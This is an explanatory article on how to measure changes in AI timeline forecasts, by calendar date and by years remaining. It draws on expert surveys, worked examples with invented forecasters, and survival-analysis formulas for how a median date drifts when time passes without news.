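# Measuring Changes in AI Timelines by Calendar Date and by Years Remaining

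## Two ways to state when AI will arrive

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually human level. The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, although definitions vary among forecasters. People have published such forecasts since the 1950s. A forecaster can give a date ("2061") or the number of years remaining ("45 years from now"). On the day of the forecast, these are the same claim. But when forecasts from different years are compared, the two measures can give different answers about whether timelines have become shorter.

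In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported that the combined forecast from a survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. The forecast date was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022, because it had moved two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059, and six years had passed between the surveys.

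The same group later described the same two surveys by date. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that the expected date had "moved only one year earlier", from 2061 to 2060. (Small changes to the code and the data cleaning had turned 2059 into 2060.) Both descriptions are arithmetically correct, but readers would think the experts had changed their minds a good deal if they saw only the first, and hardly at all if they saw only the second.

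### Dates, distances and the time between

Some terms first. The arrival date, D, is the calendar date a forecast gives for the event. The statement date, s, is the day on which the forecaster made the forecast. Years remaining, R, is the distance between them:

R = D − s

The event must stay the same throughout. The AI Impacts surveys use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

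Forecasters are rarely sure of a single year, so D is usually the median forecast, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) uses that definition for its "median arrival date" and lists it separately from the modal year, the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. The two can differ by years, so a comparison has to use the same one for both the earlier and the later forecast.

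Now take two forecasts of the same event, an earlier one with subscript 1 and a later one with subscript 2. Then R₁ = D₁ − s₁ and R₂ = D₂ − s₂. Subtract the first equation from the second:

R₂ − R₁ = (D₂ − D₁) − (s₂ − s₁)

The change in years remaining equals the change in arrival date minus the time elapsed. In the surveys as Grace first reported them, the predicted arrival date moved two years earlier while six years passed, so the years remaining fell by eight (−8 = −2 − 6).

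The two measures of change always differ by exactly the time between the two forecasts, regardless of the forecaster or anything about AI. The choice of measure hardly matters for forecasts made a month apart, but for forecasts made decades apart it can determine whether timelines appear to have shortened or lengthened.

How much the choice of measure matters depends on how large the elapsed time is relative to the change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use both measures in one footnote of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND. They report that the survey median for HLMI came 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, which is a change in date, and that forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus went "from 50 years to five years", which is a change in years remaining. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* puts the Metaculus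 drop within a five-year window, so about five of those 45 years are elapsed time. The two changes are therefore 13 and about 40 years when measured by date, or 14 and 45 when measured by years remaining. Mixing the measures does little harm here, because both changes are much larger than the elapsed time. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, by contrast, elapsed time accounted for three quarters of the "eight years".

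Four invented forecasters show the possibilities. In 2015 all four expect AGI in 2045. Ten years later each gives a new forecast.

| Forecaster | Arrival date, 2015 → 2025 | Years remaining, 2015 → 2025 | Timeline by date | Timeline by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps the date | 2045 → 2045 | 30 → 20 | unchanged | 10 years shorter |
| Boris keeps the distance | 2045 → 2055 | 30 → 30 | 10 years longer | unchanged |
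| Chloe moves the date later, by less than the time elapsed | 2045 → 2050 | 30 → 25 | 5 years longer | 5 years shorter |
| Dmitri moves the date earlier | 2045 → 2035 | 30 → 10 | 10 years shorter | 20 years shorter |

A timeline has shortened by date if the forecaster now names an earlier year, as only Dmitri does. It has shortened by distance if the event is now closer than it was at the time of the first forecast, which is true for everyone but Boris. Anna has not changed her forecast in ten years, so her timeline is the same by date but ten years shorter by distance.

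For Chloe, the two measures point in opposite directions. Her predicted date moved five years later, but the number of years remaining fell by five, so her timeline can correctly be described as longer or shorter. This happens whenever the date moves later by less than the time elapsed between forecasts. If the date moves later by more than that, the timeline is longer on both measures. If it moves earlier, the timeline is shorter on both, though by different amounts.

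Some real forecasters are like Chloe. The online discussion *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?* opened by asking for people whose latest estimate put AGI "further into the future" than their earlier one. That could mean a later calendar date or more years from today, and whether one commenter qualifies depends on which is meant. In 2015, the commenter had expected AGI in about ten years, so around 2025. By the time of the reply, in about 2022, their median was around 2030. The date had moved five years later, but the time remaining had fallen from ten years to about eight. Another commenter had founded a startup in 2016 to build safe AGI before 2030, and had since come to see AGI as too distant for any sensible estimate. That timeline got longer by both measures.

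### Drawing forecasts on a chart

Project managers have a standard chart for tracking changes in a planned completion date. *Developing a Milestone History Monitor* (2008), from Tasmania's Department of Premier and Cabinet, explains how to draw one. The horizontal axis shows the review dates, when the manager reconsiders the schedule, and the vertical axis shows the completion date expected at each review. A diagonal line marks the points where the two dates are equal. Completion dates still in the future always lie above the diagonal, and the project finishes when the line connecting its plotted dates meets it.

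In the department's example, a manager expected on 1 January 2008 to complete a tender on 8 April. By the 1 April review, the planned date was 18 April. The date had slipped by 10 days while 91 days passed, so the time left had fallen by 81 days, from 98 to 17. As in Chloe's case, completion was closer even though the expected date had moved later.

For AI forecasts, the horizontal axis shows the statement date and the vertical axis shows the arrival date. If both axes use the same scale, the line where the two dates are equal runs at 45 degrees. Years remaining are the vertical gap between a forecast and this diagonal. Anna's fixed date is a horizontal line that meets the diagonal in 2045, when her forecast falls due. Boris's constant distance is a line that runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it. A forecast like his, whose arrival date moves later by about one year per year, is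 a receding forecast. Chloe's line climbs less steeply than the diagonal, so the gap closes slowly. Dmitri's line slopes down, so the gap closes fast.

If the arrival date moves m years later each year, the number of years remaining changes by m − 1 each year. This change is −1 for Anna, 0 for Boris, −0.5 for Chloe and −2 for Dmitri.

A real project can follow several of these patterns in turn. Explain xkcd's *2014*, a wiki page named after a comic strip's number, tabulates the planned launch dates of the James Webb Space Telescope. In 1997 the launch was planned for 2007, ten years away. From 2002 to 2006 the forecast receded: the planned date moved from 2010 to 2014, and the launch stayed eight years away. The date then held at 2014 for two years, and the time left fell from eight years to six. Over the whole record, from 1997 to the launch in December 2021, the planned date moved 14 years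 later in 24 years, and the time left fell from ten years to zero.

The 2018 comic fits a straight line with a slope of about ⅔ to these dates and extends it until it meets the diagonal in late 2026. It offers the consolation that the slope is less than one. The telescope launched five years before the projected date. The chart is a good record of how a forecast has moved, but extending the line requires the further assumption that forecasters will keep moving it at the same rate.

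AI Futures Project has drawn the AI version for two of its own forecasters, with medians going back to 2018. One stretch is as flat as Anna's line, since Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025. If 2027 means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, his years remaining fell from about four and a half to two and a half over that period.

The chart can also be drawn with years remaining on the vertical axis. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post about a database of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, does this, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* does the same with a revised version of that database. On this chart Boris's line is flat, and Anna's falls by a year every year. People tend to read a flat line as "no change", so choosing the vertical axis comes close to choosing how to measure change.

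A reader of the blog post copied the distance chart, gave both axes the same scale, and added diagonal lines running "down and to the right", so that all forecasts naming the same year fell on one line. The early forecasts then seemed to belong to a single "robots by 2000" school of thought, and hardly anyone, early or late, had picked 2006. These clusters are one person's interpretation, and with so few points some clusters will turn up by chance. But no one could have looked for shared target years on the original chart without first adding the dates back in.

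### Which number answers which question

People ask whether timelines have shortened for at least three different reasons, and no single number serves all of them.

Someone who wants to know how long there is to prepare needs years remaining. Suppose a government program will take 22 years to complete. In 2015, all four forecasters' dates left enough time for it. In 2025, Boris's and Chloe's still do, but Anna's does not, even though her forecast has not changed. A planner can use a date such as 2045 only by comparing it with the current year. The field used to describe timelines in years remaining. According to Forethought, "short timelines" before ChatGPT meant something like 10 to 20 years, so work should start now because preparation could take a long time. "Long timelines" meant no sign of AGI in the next 30 years, so such work was premature. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024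 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they believed they had. The years remaining to a median forecast are not a guaranteed lead time, because the forecaster gives even odds that the event comes sooner.

Checking whether a forecaster was right requires a calendar date. "Thirty years away" can't be judged true or false without knowing when the forecaster said it, which fixes the predicted date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used both measures on the same 95 forecasts as the blog post. They counted the years from each prediction to the predicted arrival to see whether forecasters favor a particular distance. They used calendar dates to identify the predictions that had already failed, and found 15 whose date had passed.

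Dates also answer the suspicion that a receding forecast can never be wrong. Boris may say "thirty years" for the rest of his life, but his 2015 forecast still points to 2045 and his 2025 forecast to 2055, so he can avoid being wrong only if the old forecasts are discarded. However, if a date was a median, its passing without AI is weaker evidence against the forecaster than it looks. A forecaster who honestly gives even odds that AI will arrive by a given date should expect about half of such dates to pass without it.

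When most people hear that timelines have shortened, they probably want to know whether new evidence changed the forecaster's mind. Neither measure can settle this, because each depends on what counts as "no change". The date measure shows no change for Anna, who keeps the same date, and the distance measure shows none for Boris, who keeps the same number of years remaining. It isn't clear why a sensible forecaster should do either when nothing has happened.

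Ten years have passed and AGI has not arrived. Anyone who gave AGI some chance of arriving between 2015 and 2025 now has to move that chance to later years, which makes their median date later even if they have read no news in the meantime. One commenter in the online discussion described the extreme case, apparently as a joke, remarking that most people who predicted that AGI would arrive before 2022 had surely increased their timelines since.

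*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which sorts individual forecasters' revisions into sooner and later by calendar date alone, notes that Bayesians (people who revise their probabilities by the rules of probability theory) should not be able to predict the direction of their own updates. This principle applies to the probability of AGI by a given year, averaged over all possible outcomes, including AGI arriving early. It does not apply to the median date among only those futures in which AGI has not yet arrived, which predictably drifts later.

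The comparison needs a baseline, the no-news forecast, which is the earlier forecast updated only on the fact that the event has not yet happened. The net update is the new forecast minus the no-news forecast, or the part of the change that elapsed time does not explain. Suppose Chloe's no-news date in 2025 would have been 2048. Then what she learned over the decade moved her AGI forecast two years later, to 2050. If her no-news date would have been 2053, what she learned moved her forecast three years earlier, even though 2050 is later than her previous date of 2045. We can't tell which is true from her two medians alone, because the no-news date depends on how she spread her probability across the years in 2015.

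## Converting forecasts so that they can be compared

A net update compares two forecasts, so both must first be converted to a statement date and an arrival date, with a rough estimate of how far off each date could be. Published forecasts usually come in other forms, such as "2030", "within thirty years" or "a 10% chance in a decade", and they were often made years before their publication date.

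### From a published forecast to two numbers

Years remaining should be counted from the date the forecaster made the forecast. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts by what year they saw a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They sent out the questions between November 2012 and May 2013. A short version of the results appeared in 2014, the full chapter in 2016, and a copy on a preprint server in August 2025. The overall median was 2040, which is about 27 years from the survey, 24 from the chapter and 15 from the preprint. Counting from the preprint would therefore understate the years remaining by almost half.

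The gap is smaller in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). Its respondents gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which was 41 years away when they answered in 2019 and 38 years away when the paper came out in June 2022. The paper also cites the 2016 survey of AI researchers under the year 2018, so the year in a citation isn't a reliable statement date either.

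The next step is to decide what date a bare year stands for, since "2030" could mean any day from January to December. AI Futures Project reads it as the middle of the year, 2030.5, unless the forecaster was more exact. The end of 2029 becomes 2030.0, and December 2030 becomes 2030.95. The middle is a sensible choice because it can't be wrong by more than six months, while January 1 can be too early by up to a year. The same rule works for the date of a statement when only the year is known.

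Such a convention can make a forecast appear to change when the forecaster's view has not. In August 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo put his median at about the end of 2029, and in November he said "around 2030". Under the convention, these forecasts are half a year apart, though he may have meant the same thing both times.

When a forecaster gives a number of years rather than a date, it is better to add that number to the exact date of the statement and round only at the end. In February 2024 Kokotajlo expected to reach a 50% chance of AGI in about three years, which the group recorded as 2027. Three years from February 2024 is February 2027, or 2027.1, but a forecast recorded only as 2027 counts as 2027.5. Rounding too early therefore added almost five months.

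A forecast of "within thirty years" is harder to convert. Made in 1990, it could mean "around 2020" or "some time between now and 2020", which has a midpoint of 2005. Some forecasts have no probability attached, and AI Impacts notes that it is unclear whether people who simply say when AI will come mean the date by which they think it is 50% likely. Others give no date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4% of respondents chose "never" for the 50% question and 16.5% did so for the 90% question. The survey's averages exclude these answers. A median could have included them by counting "never" as later than any date, which would have made the median later or left it unchanged.

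Some forecasts can be converted only to a lower limit on the date. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people said when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never", so the median answer is some time after 2056. AI Impacts reports it as ">2056" on one page but as "2056" on its page about historical predictions, where it compares the figure with dates that similar people gave in public statements.

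Once D and s are settled, the next step is to compute R, keep both measures, and track the rounding error. Each bare year can be off by up to half a year, so R can be off by up to a year if both its dates are bare. A change in arrival date can also be off by up to a year, and a change in years remaining, which depends on four dates, by up to two. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over the year, their combined standard deviation is about 0.4 years for two bare dates and 0.6 for four. Finding the month of each statement, which is often possible, halves the worst-case error in years remaining.

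Misdating a forecast by a year matters more when the predicted date is close. Suppose someone forecasts in 2020 that AGI will arrive in 2060, and a reader misdates the forecast to 2021. The years remaining drop from 40 to 39, an error of 2.5%. If the forecast was instead made in 2025 for 2028, and the reader misdates it to 2026, the years remaining drop from three to two, an error of 33%.

A small error in a long-range forecast can still spoil a comparison if the change being measured is also small. The combined forecast in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) was 36.6 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 37. The 0.4-year difference is small relative to the forecast, but it is a fifth of the two years by which the arrival date had moved since 2016.

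The result of a single survey may be reported as several different dates. The combined forecast from the 2016 survey was 2061. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also gives 2057, as the simple median of the answers to one form of the question, although that median was 40 years, which would be 2056 if counted from 2016. Zhang and colleagues give the survey's result as 2058. Comparing the 2057 date with a combined forecast from another survey would show a change of several years even if no expert had revised a forecast.

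### Two codings of the same old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala faced all of these problems with the 95 predictions they studied. Some gave ranges, some gave medians, and some were about superintelligence or AI slightly below human level. Armstrong himself assigned each prediction a single date. He replaced a range with its midpoint, rounded down, and kept any year that was given a 50% chance. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's date. If a prediction covered only partial AI or only superintelligence, he used its date unadjusted, because the list had roughly equal numbers of each. For phrases like "within thirty years" or "during this century", he read extracts from the source to judge whether the speaker meant a range or an end date.

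That last judgment can move a prediction by decades. AI Impacts objected that this procedure could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although people probably mean much the same thing by both.

AI Impacts coded the statements again, looking for two dates in each. The first was the earliest date at which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The second was the latest date at which it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date, 2080.

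This method avoids cutting ranges in half, but the first of its two dates is often later than the one the person believes. A statement that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 is coded as 3000. A yes to a question about AI in 2060 is coded as 2060, even if the person would also have said yes to 2020.

| Reading | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's single date, original 95 predictions | 2030 | 2040 |
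| Armstrong's single date, revised list | 2030 | 2046 |
| Earliest date at which AI is more likely than not | 2037 | 2067 |
| Latest date at which AI is less likely than not | 2033 | 2067 |

AI Impacts' revision had also cut the list from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing ones. The median under Armstrong's coding stayed at 2030. The seven-year gap between 2030 and 2037 therefore comes from how people read the statements and which statements yield a date under each reading. The means moved much further, but a few extreme predictions dominate them.

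Seven years is a lot when measuring whether timelines have moved. Anyone comparing old predictions with new ones has to code both by the same rule, and ideally try a second rule to see whether the answer changes. Armstrong and Sotala invited readers to do this with their data.

### What the wording of the question does

A survey can ask everyone the same question, which removes most of the guesswork about what their phrases mean. Its wording can also push answers toward either years remaining or a calendar date. AI Impacts (2022) asked "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% or 90% probability of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom asked "By what year" and offered every year from 2012 to 5000.

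Someone who likes round numbers will answer "30 years" to the first question and "2050" to the second. If they repeat these answers five years later, the first forecast recedes like Boris's, while the second stays on its date like Anna's. Yet the person may have had no view about whether AI had come closer. Each wording makes people more likely to keep one measure constant, and an analyst who uses that measure will find little change.

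The published medians suggest that people do round like this. In the 2016 survey, which asked for a number of years, the HLMI medians were 15, 40 and 100 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% questions. For surgeons they were 10, 30 and 50 years. Among the medians for seven such milestones, the only one that wasn't round was 13.5 years, for retail salespeople. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023, and the HLMI medians are again round, at 5, 20 and 50 years. The 20-year median corresponds to 2043, which isn't a round date.

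In Müller and Bostrom's survey, by contrast, the 50% medians were mostly round as dates rather than as distances. The four groups' medians were 2040, 2048, 2050 and 2050, or about 27, 35, 37 and 37 years away. The pattern is weaker for the 10% question, where the medians ran from 2020 to 2024. One group answered in December 2012 and had a median of 2022, so some of its members may have thought "ten years" and added that to the current year.

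This is thin evidence, because a single median can be round by luck. The proper test is to count whether individual answers end in zero or five too often. Nobody seems to have published such a count for an AI survey, though it would be easy enough to do with the anonymized responses that AI Impacts has released.

Research on other subjects suggests that forecasters probably round. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Bradburn found that people who report how many days ago something happened favor values such as 14, 21, 30 and 60, with wider gaps between values for longer times. Shape of Code's *Rounding in reported task implementation time* (2023), a blog post on software projects, says that people often choose round numbers when they estimate how long a task will take. Neither source covers forecasts decades ahead, where rounding would probably be coarser, if anything.

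Wording may also change how far away the event seems. In *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2009) compared questions of the form "How many days until" with "On what date". When the interval was uncertain, people gave consistently shorter estimates if asked for the number of days. LeBoeuf and Shafir attribute this to people counting forward from the present and stopping too soon. Larger units led to higher estimates, and a warning about stopping too soon reduced the effect.

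If this holds for AI, surveys that use years remaining will produce shorter timelines than surveys that use dates. The existing surveys can't confirm it. The 2016 survey used years remaining and produced a longer timeline, 40 years, than Müller and Bostrom's survey, which used dates and produced about 27. But the two surveys had different respondents, and HLMI had to beat human workers at every task in the 2016 survey, while in Müller and Bostrom's it only had to match a typical human in most professions.

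Whether respondents supply the time or the probability has a much larger effect. In the 2023 survey, half the people who got the HLMI question gave the number of years until a 50% chance, and their median was 20. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within a set number of years. Their median was 30% for the 20-year question and reached 50% only for the 40-year question.

Published summaries can leave it unclear whether respondents gave a calendar year or a number of years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines one format as asking for "an estimated year", but later on the same page describes participants giving a number of years. Readers have to check the questionnaire to know which measure respondents had in mind.

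### Fixed events and fixed horizons

Economists have the same problem with forecasts of growth and inflation. They distinguish fixed-event forecasts, which are about a set period such as calendar 2027, from fixed-horizon forecasts, which always look the same distance ahead, such as the next 12 months. Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021) point out in *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts* that policymakers usually want to look a constant distance ahead, but the US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks every quarter about the current and the next calendar year, so the horizon shrinks as the year goes on.

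The usual fix is a weighted average, with weights that depend on how much of each calendar year falls inside the next 12 months. At the end of March 2027, the next 12 months contain nine months of 2027 and three of 2028. If a forecaster expects growth of 2% in 2027 and 3% in 2028, the 12-month forecast is

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 3% = 2.25%

Knüppel and Vladu (2025), in *Approximating Fixed‐Horizon Forecasts Using Fixed‐Event Forecasts*, found that the best weights are often very different from those the usual method gives. This is because "growth in 2027" usually compares the average level of the economy in 2027 with the average level in 2026, so it partly reflects what happened during 2026. Suppose output climbs steadily from 100 to 104 during 2026 and then stands still. Its average is 102 in 2026 and 104 in 2027, so growth in 2027 is measured as about 2% even though output did not rise that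 year. The current-year forecast therefore largely reflects changes that have already happened, but the usual method gives it most of the weight in spring.

In the working paper of the same title (Knüppel and Vladu, 2016), the best weight on the current year for growth forecasts made in March was zero, compared with 0.75 under the usual method. In the example, a weight of zero would raise the 12-month forecast from 2.25% to 3%. Knüppel and Vladu could check their weights because the firm Consensus Economics collects both kinds of forecast. Across 12 countries and the euro area, the new weights cut the average squared error by more than half.

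None of these weights can convert an AI timeline. Growth builds up month by month, so it makes sense to combine nine months' worth from one year with three from the next. But AGI arrives only once, so it makes no sense to take three-quarters of an arrival in 2040. Knüppel and Vladu also based their weights on assumptions about how growth in one month relates to growth in another, and tested the result on more than two decades of forecasts, whereas there are no past AGI arrivals to test against. Ganics and colleagues add that the method doesn't apply directly to forecasts given as probability distributions, even economic ones, and an AI timeline is a probability distribution.

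The distinction itself carries over to AI forecasts. "The chance of AGI by 2040" is a fixed-event forecast, and its window is 14 years long in 2026 but four years long in 2036. "The chance of AGI within ten years" is a fixed-horizon forecast. Its window is always ten years long, but it ends in 2036 for a forecast made in 2026 and in 2046 for one made in 2036. The two questions are the same only when asked in 2030.

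A probability is harder to convert than a median date. If a forecaster says in 2026 that there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2040, the chance of AGI within ten years depends on how much of that 40% falls after 2036, which the forecaster hasn't stated.

The AI researcher surveys ask for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and as Adamczewski points out, these periods end in different calendar years for each survey. The median answers were 1%, 10% and 30% in 2016, and 10%, 30% and 50% in 2023. Measured by years remaining, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years rose from 10% to 30%.

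The forecasts can be compared by date using 2036. The 2016 respondents directly gave a 10% chance by that year, since it was 20 years away. The 2023 respondents gave 10% by 2033 and 30% by 2043, and a straight line between those points gives 16% by 2036. The forecast chance therefore rose from 10% to about 16%, although the 2023 figure could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on how the respondents spread their probability between 2033 and 2043.

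## Calculating what the passage of time alone does to a forecast

Life expectancy is an everyday parallel to the no-news forecast. Cook's blog post *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé* repeats a reader's figures for British women, who can expect to live to 81 at birth, to 82 at age 20 and to 85 at age 65. The figure rises even if a woman's health hasn't improved, because the average at birth includes women who die before 65, and a 65-year-old can no longer be one of them. Her expected date of death has moved four years later, while her expected years remaining have fallen from 81 to 20.

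The median date of an AGI forecast drifts in the same way, and a short formula gives the size of the drift.

### The no-news median

Let F(t) be the cumulative probability, according to the earlier forecast, that AGI arrives by date t. F is zero on the day of the forecast and one half at the median date. The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that AGI has not arrived by t.

Now let s be the date of the new forecast, and suppose the forecaster has learned only that AGI has not arrived by then. The probability F(s), which belonged to dates now past, is gone. What remains is S(s), and the forecaster has to scale it up until it totals 1. The chance of arrival by a later date t is therefore

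(F(t) − F(s)) / S(s)

The no-news median, m, is the date at which this chance reaches one half. Setting the expression equal to ½ and replacing S(s) with 1 − F(s) gives

F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

If a forecaster gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by now and it has not arrived, their median should move to the old forecast's 60th percentile, the date by which they gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving. If the old median date has just passed without AGI, F(s) is 50%, and the new median is the old 75th percentile.

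F(s) can't be negative, so the no-news median can't be earlier than the old median. It is later whenever the forecaster gave AGI some chance of arriving in the years that have passed. So Dmitri, the invented forecaster whose median moved from 2045 to 2035, must have learned something besides the fact that AGI had not arrived.

Wang, Crawford and colleagues (2023), in *reslife*, give an equivalent formula for the median time left, which statisticians call the median residual lifetime. On one of the curves they fit to breast cancer data with their software, the median survival time left is 4.2 years for a patient one year in and 2.9 years for a patient ten years in. Over those nine years, the Median date moves 7.7 years later, from year 5.2 to year 12.9, even though the median time left shrinks.

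The rate of drift follows from the same rule. Suppose a few months pass without AGI and remove 2% of the probability, all of it from before the median. The two sides now differ by 2%, so the median has to move later until it has taken 1% from the far side. That takes longer if the forecaster put little probability on the years around the median. Let f(t) be the probability density, the chance per year that the original forecast gave to dates around t. The median then moves later by

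f(s) / (2f(m)) years per year

Years remaining change by this rate minus one. They stay constant only if the density today is exactly twice the density at the median.

The formula is easier to read in terms of the hazard rate, f(t)/S(t), which is the chance per year that AGI arrives at date t, given that it has not arrived before then. Half of the remaining probability lies beyond the median, so S(m) is half of S(s), and the drift becomes today's hazard rate divided by the hazard rate at the median date. The median date therefore moves by less than a year per year if the forecaster expects the hazard rate to be higher at the median date than it is today, and by more than a year if they expect it to be lower.

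### Four shapes of forecast

Suppose four forecasts made in 2015 all have a median of 2045 but spread the probability differently. Ten years pass without AGI, and the forecasters learn nothing else.

| Shape of the 2015 forecast | Chance it gave to AGI by 2025 | No-news median in 2025 | Years remaining, 2015 → 2025 | Drift per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certainty about 2045 | almost 0% | 2045 | 30 → 20 | 0 |
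| Uniform, 2015 to 2075 | 17% | 2050 | 30 → 25 | half a year |
| Constant hazard rate | 21% | 2055 | 30 → 30 | 1 year |
| Heavy tail, counted from 1956 | 23% | 2060 | 30 → 35 | 1.5 years |

The near-certain forecast is a bell curve around 2045 with a standard deviation of two years. It assigned almost no probability to the decade that passed, so its median stays put, as Anna's did. The median starts to move later only as 2045 gets close. If 2045 arrives without AGI, the no-news median is about 16 months after that, and it keeps moving later as more time passes.

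The uniform forecast assigns the same probability to every year from 2015 to 2075, so its median in 2015 is 2045. By 2025, ten of the 60 years have passed, and the median of the remaining 50 is 2050. Because the density is constant, f(s) and f(m) cancel, and the median moves later by half a year per year. Chloe's median moved at this rate. If her 2015 forecast was uniform, she had no reason to change her mind over those ten years and did not change it.

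With a constant hazard rate, AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 2.3% for a median 30 years away. The likely remaining wait therefore stays the same however long the forecaster has already waited. Hall and Wellner (2017) give the matching result for averages in *Estimation of Mean Residual Life*, where the expected time left is the same at every age. A forecaster with these beliefs should therefore keep giving Boris's answer of "thirty years away". AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* more cautiously says that some reasonable probability distributions for AI's arrival "look the same after seeing time pass".

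In the heavy-tailed forecast, the chance of AGI per year falls as the field gets older. The forecast measures the field's age from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI research, and its median wait is always about half that age. The median wait was about 30 years in 2015, when the field was 59 years old, and about 35 years in 2025, when it was 69. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long alien technologies might last, derives this kind of distribution from Lindy's law, the idea that a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its age. The forecast applies the same idea to how long the absence of AGI will last.

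The last three forecasts gave fairly similar chances of AGI by 2025, from 17% to 23%, but their no-news medians differ by up to ten years. Each median moves to roughly the old 60th percentile, which is much further from the old median when the distribution has a heavy tail.

Many forecasts fall between these shapes. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) describes the Weibull distribution, in which a number, k, determines whether the hazard rate rises, stays constant or falls. With k = 2, the hazard rate grows in proportion to the time elapsed. Such a forecast made in 2015, again with a median of 2045, would have a no-news median of about 2046.6 in 2025.

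A rising hazard rate makes sense for a goal that requires many steps. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a 2022 forum post, uses the example of whether India will have 200 nuclear warheads by the end of 2023. India had an estimated 160 in 2021 and must build the 161st before the 162nd, so reaching 200 is very unlikely at first and becomes more likely as the stock grows. Someone who thinks AGI requires solving a long list of problems should expect little drift in the early years.

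A forecast can also have a gap, meaning a span of years with no probability. A commenter in *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* gives the example of someone who thinks AGI is likely before 2050 but, if it hasn't come by then, must be impossible or need far more advanced technology. As an invented example of a similar view, suppose a forecaster in 2025 spreads 60% evenly over 2025 to 2050 and the other 40% evenly over 2100 to 2200. Their median is about 2046. After eight years without AGI, it has moved to about 2050. It then jumps to 2100, even without a dramatic event in 2033, because there is no probability between 2050 and 2100.

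### Laplace's rule and the age of the field

The estimated chance of AGI can fall as the field gets older even if the true hazard rate is constant. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this can happen when nobody knows how large the rate is, because each year without success is evidence that it is small.

For example, suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of AGI is fixed at either 10% or 1%, with even odds between the two. The median wait is then about 17 years. Now suppose ten years pass without AGI. The chance of this was 90% if the yearly chance is 1%, but only 35% if it is 10%. The forecaster should now be 72% confident in the lower figure, which makes the median wait about 38 years. Over those ten years, the median date has moved back by 30 years, although the forecaster never thought AGI was getting harder.

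Laplace's rule of succession applies the same reasoning to an unknown hazard rate. If all n cases so far have had some feature, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next case will have it (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). Laplace's example was that the sun had risen every day so far. For AI, each case is a year, and the feature is that AGI did not arrive. The rule assumes that the yearly chance of AGI arriving is constant but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first year.

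The chance of k more years without AGI is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

This equals one half when k = n + 1, so after n years without success, the median wait is n + 1 years. Each further year without success makes the wait one year longer and starts it one year later, so the median date moves two years later.

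*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. Counting from 1956, 64 years had passed without success by the end of 2020. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. The median wait is 65 years, so the median date is 2085. If AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2030, the median date would be 2105.

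The average wait under Laplace's rule is infinite because the rule gives so much probability to very long waits. Of the average and the median, only the median gives a usable date.

The result depends heavily on the year the count starts. Davidson also tried 2000, roughly when he thinks researchers could first afford as much computing power as the human brain uses. Starting then leaves only 20 failures to count, which gives a 43% chance by 2036 and a median of 2041 instead of 2085. With either start, the median moves two years later for each further year of failure.

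The length of a "trial" matters less for an old field. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while the other treats it as ten one-year trials and gives 52%. Sevilla and Erdil remove the discrepancy by setting the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, to 1/(1 + t/T). The median wait is then T. For AGI at the end of 2020, this changes the median wait only from 65 years to 64.

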